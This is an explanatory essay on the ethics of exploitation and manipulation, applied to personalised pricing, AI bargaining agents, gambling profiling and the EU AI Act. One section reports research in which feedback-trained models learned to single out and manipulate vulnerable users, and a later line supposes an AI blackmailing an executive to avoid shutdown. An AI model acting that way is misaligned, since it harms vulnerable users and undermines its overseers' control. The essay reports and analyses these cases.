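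Other structural accounts require an earlier injustice, but Zwolinski's *Structural Exploitation* (2011) argues that background injustice should play fairly little part in judging whether a deal is exploitative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the example of someone stranded in the desert through her own poor planning who must hand over everything she owns to be rescued. Nobody treated her unjustly before the rescuer arrived. There can also be injustice without exploitation, as when an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it.

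*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises definitions that consider only the transaction and ignore its social context. But the two approaches may answer different questions. An unjust economy can explain why so many people need work badly enough to accept a terrible wage, but we still have to look at the wage to know whether a particular employer took unfair advantage of that need.

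### Is it worse than doing nothing?

If the hiker is better off with the $1,000 water than without it, it may seem strange to blame the seller more than someone who never went to the desert. Philosophers usually discuss this puzzle in connection with sweatshops. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) imagines two American electronics firms. Many people criticize one for using sweatshops in China and praise the other for using automated factories in California, even though the second firm does nothing for poor workers abroad.

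The argument in defence of the first firm has three premises:

1. A firm may choose not to hire poor workers abroad at all.
2. Hiring them can't be morally worse than not hiring them, provided that they agree voluntarily, both sides benefit and nobody else is harmed.
3. An option that is no worse than a permissible option is also permissible.
4. Therefore, the firm may hire them on any terms that meet these conditions, however low the wage.

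The second premise is called the non-worseness claim. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks some sweatshop wages are wrong has to reject at least one premise.

The equivalent premise about the desert seller is false, because it would be wrong for him to leave the hiker to die. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, describes a man who bought a dose of a drug for $10 and will sell it to a dying woman only for 90% of her income for the rest of her life. He ought to sell it to her at a reasonable price, so he can't defend himself by saying he was free to keep it. Berkey thinks many multinational firms are in a similar position, because they benefit from global injustice and therefore owe something to the people it harms. That claim is much more controversial, since most people deny that firms have any duty to hire workers abroad. But if he is right, the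 firm in California may deserve more criticism than it gets.

Critics of the second premise say that being free to start a relationship doesn't make someone free to set its terms. People don't have to become parents, for example, but if they do, they have to look after their children. Defenders of the premise accept this for families but deny it for employers. Kates therefore argues from how people produce things together. If A bakes a cake alone, he can give B as thin a slice as he likes. If A supplies the oven and the ingredients and B does the baking, B has a claim to some of the cake, even though A could have chosen another baker. Sweatshop workers are like B. They help to make what the firm sells, so their wages are a share they have a claim to rather than a gift.

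This is a good answer to people who describe low wages as a modest form of help. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the price of the water, because the hiker did nothing to produce it. Landstrom criticises the premise differently in *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds*, arguing that the choice facing potential sweatshop workers is itself morally problematic because of how it constrains them.

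Another difficulty concerns the people who don't get hired. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 500 sweatshop jobs. If the firm owes decent pay only to the people it hires, only those 500 can complain, though the other 9,500 would gladly change places with them. Berkey concludes that the firm wrongs all the applicants, because it has a duty to all of them to hire some of them on decent terms. He adds that the firm takes advantage of the people it turns away, since their willingness to work for so little helps keep wages down.

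One can also reject the third premise. Vrousalis gives the ant three options and scores each for the ant and the grasshopper. Doing nothing gives them 10 and 0, hiring the grasshopper on sweatshop terms gives them 11 and 1, and offering free shelter gives them 10 and 2. Vrousalis thinks that even if the ant may do nothing, an ant who decides to help must not choose the sweatshop, because offering shelter would leave it no worse off than doing nothing. So whether an option is permissible can depend on what else is available. The awkward consequence is that an ant who is unwilling to offer shelter would have to let the grasshopper starve, which is worse for both of them than the sweatshop.

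I find the second premise least convincing. The hiker would rather pay $1,000 than go without water, but this only shows that she has no complaint about the sale itself, and she can still object to the extra $997. The argument is more useful as a warning to governments. If a government bans the sale and does nothing else, the hiker dies. When there is only one seller, capping the price at $3 works much better, because he still makes $2 and has a reason to sell. Where many firms compete, a minimum wage may also help, but some firms might lay off workers or move, and economists and philosophers argue about how often this happens. A government can also make people less vulnerable, for example with a safety net for those who refuse bad jobs.

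### Bad situations and bad judgement

The lost hiker makes no mistake when she pays $1,000 for water. She would still buy it if she had a year to think and the best advice. Other exploiters depend on their victims making a mistake. Wertheimer recognised both possibilities in a passage that Ferguson quotes, where he says that a fair price takes no special unfair advantage of "defects in the other party's decision-making capacity" or of vulnerabilities in their situation.

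Suppose a second hiker has enough water to reach the road but is panicking too much to realize it. The seller notices and charges her $1,000 too. The bottle is worth perhaps $3 to her, so she is about $997 worse off than if she had never met him. People who exploit bad judgement are more likely to harm their victims in this way. The argument about sweatshops applies only to deals that benefit both sides, so it can't excuse deals like the second hiker's.

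Panic is only one such weakness. Wood discusses the film *The Sting*, in which con men cheat a gangster by playing on his greed, arrogance and desire for revenge. Wood also distinguishes the weakness an exploiter plays on from what the exploiter gets to use. The patriot plays on the official's fear of exposure and gets to use the official's position in the government.

The first hiker needs another seller, and telling her what water costs in town wouldn't help. Someone could save the second hiker $1,000 by calming her down and looking in her pack with her. Many real victims need both kinds of help. The old man in the hospital needs cash overnight, but he may also be too frightened to ask whether the hospital would accept payment next week. Exploiting someone's judgement also comes close to manipulation, whereas the man who sells water to the first hiker only has to name his price.

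### What an exploiter needs

An exploiter must know, or at least guess, that the other person is vulnerable. The seller asks for $1,000 because he can see that the hiker is lost and thirsty. If he asked every passer-by for $1,000, he would eventually find someone desperate enough to pay but lose all his other customers. Ferguson thinks an exploiter must also believe that his gain wrongs the other person, or be at fault for not realising it. Otherwise there would be exploitation nearly everywhere. Ferguson's bus fare stays the same while the value of the ride to him changes with the weather, so on many theories most of his journeys are slightly unfair either to him or to the bus company.

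An exploiter needs bargaining power as well as knowledge. That means controlling something the other person badly wants or needs and can't easily get elsewhere. A passer-by with no water may know exactly how thirsty the hiker is, but he has nothing to sell her. If another seller is charging $3 behind the next dune, and the hiker knows it, the first seller loses his power. Having more vulnerable people around often increases an exploiter's power, as the 9,500 rejected applicants do for the sweatshop, but not always. In another of Berkey's cases, ten people are dying and one man has a single dose of the drug that could save any of them. He could demand 90% of a lifetime's income even if there were only one patient, so the other nine add nothing to his power.

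Finally, the exploiter has to gain more than he could fairly ask for, whether for himself or for someone else. The owner of the desert café knows that his customers are thirsty, and he may have the only water for miles. But he charges about what they would pay in town, so he doesn't exploit them.

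## Exploitation with AI: pricing, bargaining, gambling and vulnerable users

The man selling water in the desert can see that the hiker is thirsty. Online sellers can collect data about their customers and use software to estimate what they need and how much they would pay. AI therefore makes it much easier for an exploiter to find vulnerable people. Exploitation also requires bargaining power and an unfair gain, which are harder for an outsider to prove.

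### Personalised pricing

Companies that use personalised pricing set the price each customer sees partly from data about that customer. American critics call this surveillance pricing. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published early findings from a study of firms that sell pricing tools and advice. The findings came from documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, which together had at least 250 clients. Most of the clients the staff describe are ordinary retailers, such as grocers and clothes shops, but some are online casinos and marketplaces for people who have trouble buying on credit.

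Pricing tools can record where customers are, how they move the mouse and what they leave in the basket. A company could then infer that someone who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive is short of money, or that someone who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who won't compare prices. Several pricing firms told the FTC that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that profit margins rose by 1–4%.

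The study is much weaker evidence that shops use these tools on people in need. Its examples include a health company that promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners during a flood, and a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a discount because they would buy anyway. The law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff paper discusses only hypothetical uses like these. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, went further in the agency's press release, saying that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set targeted prices. But some of the pricing firms objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices at all.

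For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative and two partner organisations asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items into a basket on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, at the same time and for the same shop. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices they saw. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 supplied usable data, which covered five shops in four cities.

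About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the gap between the lowest and the highest averaged 13% and reached 23% for some items. Whole baskets differed by about 7%, which the researchers say could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is probably too high for most families, because it is the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. A family whose prices varied from week to week would lose much less.

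The researchers also found that age, income, race and gender didn't explain who paid more. Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data, which is consistent with the results. The results don't completely rule out targeting, since 193 volunteers are too few to reveal a small effect, and a person's income is a poor guide to how badly they need groceries that evening. Still, in the best-documented case of different customers seeing different prices, nobody has shown that the higher prices went to the needy.

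Instacart could have targeted people more precisely. It told retailers on its website that they could aim offers at customers based on their distance from a competing store. The water seller would likewise want to know how far a customer is from another source of water. Instacart also told Groundwork that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

Instacart ended the price tests in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. Consumer Reports, one of Groundwork's partners, says that Instacart will still let shops and brands test different promotions on different people.

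It seems more accurate to say that Instacart experimented on the shopper who saw eggs at $4.79 without telling her than to say it exploited her. The software didn't select her for that price based on her circumstances, and she could have bought her eggs elsewhere. She could still reasonably complain that someone else saw them at $3.99. She was also at a disadvantage because she couldn't see the other prices, and Wertheimer's fair price is one that informed buyers would agree to. But everyone on the platform had the same disadvantage.

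Another of Groundwork's findings looks more like deception. Every shopper at a Safeway in Seattle saw crackers on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some and $6.69 for others. If the higher figure was invented, it gave those shoppers false evidence that they were getting a bargain.

### When a high price takes advantage of need

Suppose a children's fever medicine normally sells for $8, and a pharmacy's software predicts that two customers would each pay $20. One is a rich man who never looks at prices, and the other is a mother whose child is ill and whose nearest alternative is an hour away. If the software charges them both $20, both overpay. The rich man could have looked at the price and bought the medicine elsewhere, but the mother, like the hiker, can't reasonably refuse, so Valdman would say that the pharmacy exploits her.

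The software can produce this result without any information about illness or distance, because it only needs to predict who will pay, and desperate people often will. A pharmacy could therefore charge people more because of their need without anyone there having decided to do so. This also makes targeting of need hard to prove, because an investigator would find no variable for desperation in the code.

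Personalised pricing can also help people. If the medicine costs the pharmacy $4 and a third customer can afford only $6, a personalised price lets him buy it when he otherwise couldn't. So the practice isn't exploitative in itself. Whether it exploits a customer depends on why she pays more, because she is rich or because she has no choice, and a prediction of what she will pay doesn't separate the two reasons.

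Campaigners tend to choose examples like the mother. Writing in the *Bronx Times*, the sponsors of a proposed ban in New York State describe parents who pay more for medicine when a child is sick and families who pay more to fly to a funeral. They say these things can happen, but give no documented case. They give a figure for only one company, ZipRecruiter, whose paying customers are employers and not obviously vulnerable. They say its profits rose by 84% after it began using data such as location and industry to set prices.

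### What American states now require

State legislators are regulating prices based on personal data without proof that companies use the data to target customers' need. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 100 bills on such pricing in 2026. Three had become law by August, and *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), the think tank's report, describes them. New York already had a disclosure law.

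| State | Who or what it covers | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Businesses, with exemptions | Tell customers when an algorithm set the price using their personal data | 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services | Don't use personal data to charge someone more for untaxed food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services; disclosure rules for other businesses | Don't personalise prices, apart from advertised discounts and other exceptions | 1 February 2027 |
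| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries and household goods | Don't vary prices using personal data, with narrower exceptions | 1 August 2027 |

New Jersey is the only one of the three newer states that lets customers sue. In Maryland, the attorney general must first give a company 45 days to correct the violation.

Maryland's law also has a problem that arises in the debate about threats and offers. It bans using personal data to set a "higher" price but doesn't specify what price to compare it with. Consumer Reports objects that without a standard price, a shop can market any price as a discount. The shop could list eggs at $9 and give nearly everyone a personal reduction. Consumer Reports also objects that the ban covers prices set for individuals but not for narrow groups. A shop could still set a price for people over 70 who live alone and far from its competitors, and who probably can't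 easily shop elsewhere.

None of these laws requires a regulator to show that a customer was vulnerable or that the price was unfair. That makes them easier to enforce, but they leave out some exploitation and can restrict pricing that isn't exploitative. They don't cover a shop that doubles the price of water for an entire flooded town, because the shop uses nobody's personal data. New Jersey's ban covers price cuts as well as increases, so the customer with $6 would get his medicine cheaply only if the discount met the conditions for an exception.

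More rules may follow. *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* (Novak, 2026) reports that a broader Californian bill passed both houses but missed the end-of-August 2026 deadline for a final vote. New York's legislature has passed an outright ban, which was still awaiting the governor's decision when Mondaq's *New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* (2026) appeared. According to the same article, the FTC proposed a policy in August of enforcing existing law "aggressively" against deceptive or unfair personalised prices. New York City's council has also approved a ban, the second by an American city according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

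### Bargains between AI agents

A shop usually sets a price that the customer can accept or refuse. When people let AI agents negotiate for them, the price depends partly on which agent negotiates better.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, tested this with language models that bought and sold goods such as electronics, cars and houses. The selling agent knew the wholesale cost and tried to maximize profit, while the buying agent had a budget and tried to pay as little as possible. Some models consistently got better deals than others, and newer, more capable models generally beat older ones. Some buyers also spent more than their budget, and some agents accepted deals that made no sense for the person they represented.

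In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, in which 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In some runs, Anthropic gave part of the group a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the rest a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger agent did better by roughly $2 to $3 an item, both when selling and when buying, which was a noticeable share of the average price of a little over $20. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did.

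Few people would call it exploitation when a good haggler gets $3 more for a used lamp. Both sides want the deal, either can walk away, and neither needs the lamp. The haggler's advantage is skill, which people accept in most markets. It isn't exploitation on Vrousalis's account either, because the haggler has no power over the other person.

The case is different if the stronger agent wins because the weaker one malfunctions. Suppose a buyer tells her agent to spend no more than $500 on a laptop, and it agrees to $650 because the seller's agent kept repeating that the offer was about to end. The buyer's own judgement is sound, but she has delegated the decision to an agent that gives in to pressure. A seller who knows that a certain model exceeds its budget under pressure, and looks for customers who use it, takes unfair advantage of them, much as the man who sells water to a panicking hiker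 does.

The losers in Anthropic's market also didn't notice that they had done worse. Someone who haggles badly in person may realise it and bring a friend next time, but someone who doesn't notice that their agent gets a slightly worse price on every purchase has no reason to replace it. If better agents cost more, richer people will tend to get better terms when they deal with poorer people. This would be unfair even if no single deal were exploitative, and it is the kind of unfairness that structural accounts of exploitation try to describe. So far, though, the evidence comes from simulations and one office market with small sums.

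### Gambling

The clearest example of exploitation by AI in the 2024 literature was a casino that offers addicts a "free bet" as they start to leave. Gabriel and colleagues took the example from a 2022 paper by Geoff Keeling and Christopher Burr, who invented it. The FTC's staff describe a very similar case, also hypothetical, in which a betting website detects a visitor's cursor drifting towards the button that closes the tab and shows a pop-up of popular sporting events. The staff also report that the pricing firms' real clients include online casinos and sports betting companies, which makes the case more plausible.

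A casino that gives a free bet to a gambling addict treats her unfairly by using her addiction, even though it charges nothing for the bet and she faces the same odds as everyone else. Suppose she is trying to leave, and a free bet worth $5 leads her to stay for three more hours and stake $1,000 in total on games that keep 4% of each stake. On average she loses $40, which leaves the casino $35 ahead. A tourist who enjoys an evening at the tables might lose the same amount and think it well spent, so prices alone don't explain the unfairness. The casino's profit from the addict depends on her being unable to leave when she has decided to.

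In *What a Gambling App Knows About You* (2021), the New York Times reported on documents about a British Sky Bet customer who had become addicted to gambling and then stopped. Profiling software labelled him a customer to "win back", and a predictive model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. He received emails promoting slot machines because the software had predicted that he was likely to open them.

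This case has most of what exploitation requires. The company stood to gain, the man had a weakness that made the gain possible, and returning to gambling was bad for him. The documents don't show that the software picked him out as an addict. It may have treated him like any customer who had stopped spending money, as a shop might email someone who hasn't bought shoes for a year. But a gambling company has good reason to suspect that some customers stopped because they had a problem. If it sends such emails without checking, it may well be at fault for not knowing, which would meet Ferguson's condition.

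The British data protection regulator later investigated the same company after a campaign group complained. In September 2024, it reprimanded the company for passing visitors' data to advertising firms before the visitors had consented, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused data to target vulnerable gamblers. As with grocery prices, there is proof of profiling but not of deliberate targeting of vulnerable people. The case against AI-assisted gambling is still stronger than the case against grocery pricing, because a model that predicts who will respond to a betting offer will tend to pick out people who struggle to stop.

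### Training that singles out susceptible users

A chatbot can also learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone giving it a profile of them. Chatbot companies ask users to rate replies, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may train the model to get more approval. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve only of honest advice and two approve only when the chatbot tells them what they want to hear. Being honest with everyone would get 98 approvals, and flattering everyone would get two. Flattering only the two users who approve of it would get all 100, so training for approval rewards the model for telling the two groups apart.

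*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with the others. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week.

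A developer who spot-checked such a model would usually see nothing wrong, because it behaves well with most users. The researchers also tried obvious remedies, including extra safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These helped in some settings, but in others they made things worse by leading the model to manipulate people more subtly.

Since the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training for approval can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The incident confirms that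 training for approval is risky, but because the model flattered people in general, it isn't evidence that a released chatbot had learned to single out susceptible users.

The users in the 2024 experiment resemble the panicking hiker more than the thirsty one. They have no urgent need that only the chatbot can meet, but they are poor judges of the advice they get. The gain is also less obvious than a casino's. If anyone gains, it is the company, which would get better ratings and perhaps more loyal customers, possibly without knowing how its model's behavior led to them. So "exploitation" is a slightly awkward word for the result, although the harm to a recovering addict would be just as bad.

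### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in having separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. Both bans are in Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the Union prohibits.

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
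2. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploitation covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. But this ban doesn't require proof that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. This difference makes sense because the thirsty hiker is fully informed, so a law that protected only people's understanding would not help her.

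*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, written while the law was still a proposal, criticised the draft for concentrating on subliminal techniques, whose effects are small at best, and for protecting people only on grounds of age and disability. It argued that any psychological trait can be a vulnerability once a system measures and uses it, and that the law should count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The European Parliament's 2023 version, which Gabriel and colleagues quote, would have covered "known or predicted personality traits". The final law covered manipulative and deceptive techniques and added protection based on people's social or economic situation, but left out personality.

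This omission matters for the cases above. The list clearly covers pensioners and people in extreme poverty, but it covers impulsive shoppers and gullible chatbot users only if a disability explains why they are so easy to influence. A gambling addict might count as disabled, though a casino would dispute that. Anyone the list doesn't cover has to rely on the ban on manipulation, which has stricter conditions.

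The European Commission published non-binding guidelines in February 2025 on how it interprets Article 5. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and whether it is significant depends on several factors, including how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, so ordinary advertising that uses AI isn't banned.

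Personalised grocery prices would rarely meet the harm condition, because an extra 80 cents on a box of eggs isn't significant harm, though overcharging a very poor family every week might be. The free bets come closer to meeting it, since gambling losses can ruin people. The condition is harder to apply to a deal that helps both sides. If a system sold the hiker her water for $1,000, its owner could argue that she suffered no harm, and Article 5 doesn't specify whether to compare her situation with no sale or with a fair one. Article 5 bans harmful uses of vulnerability without mentioning unfair terms or requiring that anyone gains, so what it bans only partly overlaps with exploitation as philosophers define it.

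Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans, so a company may face a different regulator in each country where it operates.

Article 5 doesn't mention coercion, but it could still cover a threat that exploits a listed vulnerability, such as an AI system threatening a frightened elderly man with the loss of his pension. An open threat to a healthy, prosperous adult fits neither ban well, because it needn't deceive him or impair his understanding. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already covers some of these cases. It prohibits traders from using harassment, coercion or undue influence, and defines undue influence as exploiting a position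 of power over a consumer to apply pressure. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it normally wouldn't apply to an AI system that blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, and prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

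## Persuasion and where manipulation begins

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI but leaves companies free to persuade people with it. Anyone applying such a rule has to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation. Philosophers have given several answers, and they don't even agree on what counts as persuasion.

### Three meanings of "persuasion"

In the narrow sense, persuading people means giving them reasons they can assess. Some writers count ordinary offers as persuasion in this sense, because overtime pay is a reason to work late. In the broad sense, persuasion is any way of changing someone's mind, so a man with a gun can persuade a cashier to open the till. Here, "persuasion" has a middle sense, taken from El-Sayed and colleagues, that covers honest argument and manipulation but not coercion.

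The narrow sense is convenient in ethics because calling something persuasion then amounts to defending it. In the middle sense, a brilliant teacher and a con man are both persuasive, so the word doesn't tell us whether an AI system that persuades people is doing anything wrong. But the middle sense suits research, because an experimenter can find out fairly easily whether people changed their minds, while it is much harder to find out whether they did so for good reasons.

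### A persuader whom almost nobody resists

According to El-Sayed and colleagues, persuasion differs from coercion because people can "(theoretically)" resist persuasion. If a saleswoman sells a water filter to 999 of every 1,000 people she visits, is she still persuading them?

How often people resist an influence is a poor measure of whether they can resist it. By that measure, she barely can. But a clear proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers convinces nearly everyone who follows it, and it doesn't coerce anyone. People also sometimes defy real threats, as some Germans did when they risked death by refusing to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis.

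A better test, as with threats, is what happens to someone who says no. A customer who turns the saleswoman down is no worse off than before, so she is persuading people, even if she rarely fails.

The test doesn't show why so few people refuse, though. The filter might be cheap and excellent, or she might have found wording that gets people to agree before they have thought about it. El-Sayed and colleagues presumably included "theoretically" for cases like this, where customers could resist if they realised what she was doing. If her words worked like a drug, so that customers couldn't resist even then, they would hardly be making a decision, and her method would be closer to force. There is little reason to think such words exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people almost certainly exaggerate the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising.

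### Rational persuasion and its harms

Most ethicists think rational persuasion is permissible because giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence respects their ability to judge for themselves. Rational persuasion can also stir emotion. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is growing will frighten him, but fear is a sensible response to that fact.

An acceptable method of persuasion can still have a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by a reasonable argument to feed a child a nutritious meal. The child gets ill from an allergy to one of the ingredients, which the person had no way of knowing about.

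Things are different when the persuader leaves out the important fact on purpose. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a supplement that does nothing. By luck, one trial seems to show a benefit, and the company tells customers only about that one. The trial is real and relevant, but a customer who trusts the company will draw the wrong conclusion. This is better described as manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues define to include misrepresenting information. But selecting evidence isn't always misleading. A defence lawyer presents only the evidence that helps her client, but the jury knows this and also hears from the prosecution.

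Even complete and accurate arguments can be wrong to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This doesn't seem to be manipulation, but it is still too much influence.

### Four ways to get Martin to a scan

Suppose Martin, who is 55, can't decide whether to have a scan for a rare heart condition. The scan is safe but unpleasant, and sensible people choose either way. Four things might influence him:

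- His sister tries an open guilt trip. She says, truthfully, that their mother will lie awake worrying if he doesn't go, and adds that she is telling him this to make him feel guilty.
- The clinic uses a default. It books an appointment for every man of his age, and anyone can cancel with a phone call.
- A letter from the clinic gives a true but frightening statistic, that men with his family history are twice as likely to die of the condition. It doesn't mention that their risk is 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.
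- A nurse flatters him. She says that he is obviously cleverer than most of her patients, and that clever men have the scan. She says this to everyone.

Whether these count as manipulation depends on the account. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, ask whether the influence is hidden. Blumenthal-Barby asks whether it bypasses or counters reason, though she prefers not to call such influence manipulation. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, asks whether the influencer is trying to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, asks whether the influencer cares about showing people the reasons they have. The table gives the answers these accounts seem to imply.

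| Account | Guilt trip | Default | Statistic | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | No, if its purpose is obvious | Yes, if Martin doesn't see what the letter leaves out | Yes, if he thinks the nurse means it |
| Blumenthal-Barby: bypassing or countering reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle: leading away from ideals | Only if his sister thinks the guilt is excessive | Probably not | Only if the clinic thinks the fear is excessive | Yes |
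| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Only if she would have used guilt anyway | Yes, if the clinic only wants more men to come | Yes, if the clinic only wants more men to come | Yes |

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". On this view, coercion and honest persuasion both happen openly. A robbery victim knows why he is handing over his wallet, whereas a manipulated person thinks the decision was his own and feels used when he finds out that it wasn't.

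This explains what is wrong with the letter. Martin can see the statistic, but he can't see that the clinic chose "twice as likely" because it sounds worse than one extra death in 10,000. The view doesn't require him to understand the psychology of every influence. Smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there, even if they have never thought about how disgust works. Martin can also guess why the clinic booked him an appointment, but he might not notice a box that the clinic had ticked for him in small print.

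The guilt trip is the problem case, since his sister has told him just what she is doing. Klenk thinks it is plain that people can manipulate others openly, and collects five examples:

- A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.
- A worker wants a promotion, and his rival is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. After a bad day she relapses, and he gets the job.
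- An expert in online marketing who isn't planning to have children sees more and more adverts for baby products as she nears 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but begins to have doubts anyway.
- A moderate Republican knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry. They succeed.
- In a wartime case, Japanese propagandists promise to treat Black American deserters well. The Black soldiers know it is a trick, but the promise makes the other soldiers distrust them, and the army withdraws their units.

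The wartime case is the least convincing, because the trick works only if soldiers are unsure what their comrades believe. The case of the alcoholic is much harder to explain away. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can say that she either couldn't resist the drink, in which case her rival coerced her, or could have resisted it and acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits well. Her rival didn't threaten her, and she would have lost nothing by refusing the drink. Saying that he gave her bad reasons leaves out that he chose what she found hardest to refuse.

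Radim Belohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019) offers another defence, that manipulators must hide their intentions but needn't hide the influence itself. This is true of many manipulators, such as a salesman who poses as an impartial adviser. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone has an obvious intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and so does Martin's sister.

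Klenk also objects, on more theoretical grounds, to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see it. If the buyer sees through this, the influence isn't hidden, so on this view it isn't manipulation. Klenk thinks it is odd that whether the salesman manipulated the buyer should depend on how alert or lucky the buyer is. He also worries that if people could prevent manipulation by noticing it, victims would seem partly to blame, and governments might teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them.

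This objection is weaker than the examples. One reply is that the salesman acted manipulatively but didn't manipulate the buyer, just as a robber whose victim walks away has only attempted coercion. Klenk has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks defenders of the hidden-influence view can't use it, because their view is about what manipulators do. They could also say that trying to influence someone covertly is enough for manipulation, though Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this. Neither reply helps with an open guilt trip, where nobody tries to hide anything.

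Klenk admits that the hidden-influence view has one advantage. If Martin willingly goes along with an open influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, but if he goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids this problem, and anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to tell manipulation from coercion.

### Bypassing or countering reason

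All four attempts to influence Martin fall within Blumenthal-Barby's two categories. The default bypasses his reasoning, since he may turn up only because he never got round to cancelling. Guilt and flattery work against his reasoning, although he is aware of them. The letter may do both, because he feels the fear but doesn't notice the choice of wording.

This would be far too broad as a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of dressing up for a job interview, which makes a good impression without giving the employer much evidence of anything. Blumenthal-Barby judges an influence by its features rather than its label. She asks whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person is aware of it and how it works, whether they would object if they knew, and what they could reasonably expect from whoever is influencing them.

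The last question matters a lot in Martin's case. Blumenthal-Barby compares a shopkeeper who puts expensive goods where customers will notice them with a doctor who wants a patient to take a preventive drug. The doctor tells the patient how her risk of breast cancer compares with other women's, knowing that this will affect her more than her absolute risk would. Few people mind what the shopkeeper does, but patients expect their doctors to help them decide. By this standard, the clinic's letter is worse than a similar line in an advertisement.

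Asking what people would object to is less reliable, as Blumenthal-Barby recognises. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient how many people survive an operation but not how many die. She may object if she hears that he did this to get her consent, but not if she hears that he wanted to avoid frightening her and thought the operation suited her goals, even though both descriptions can be true.

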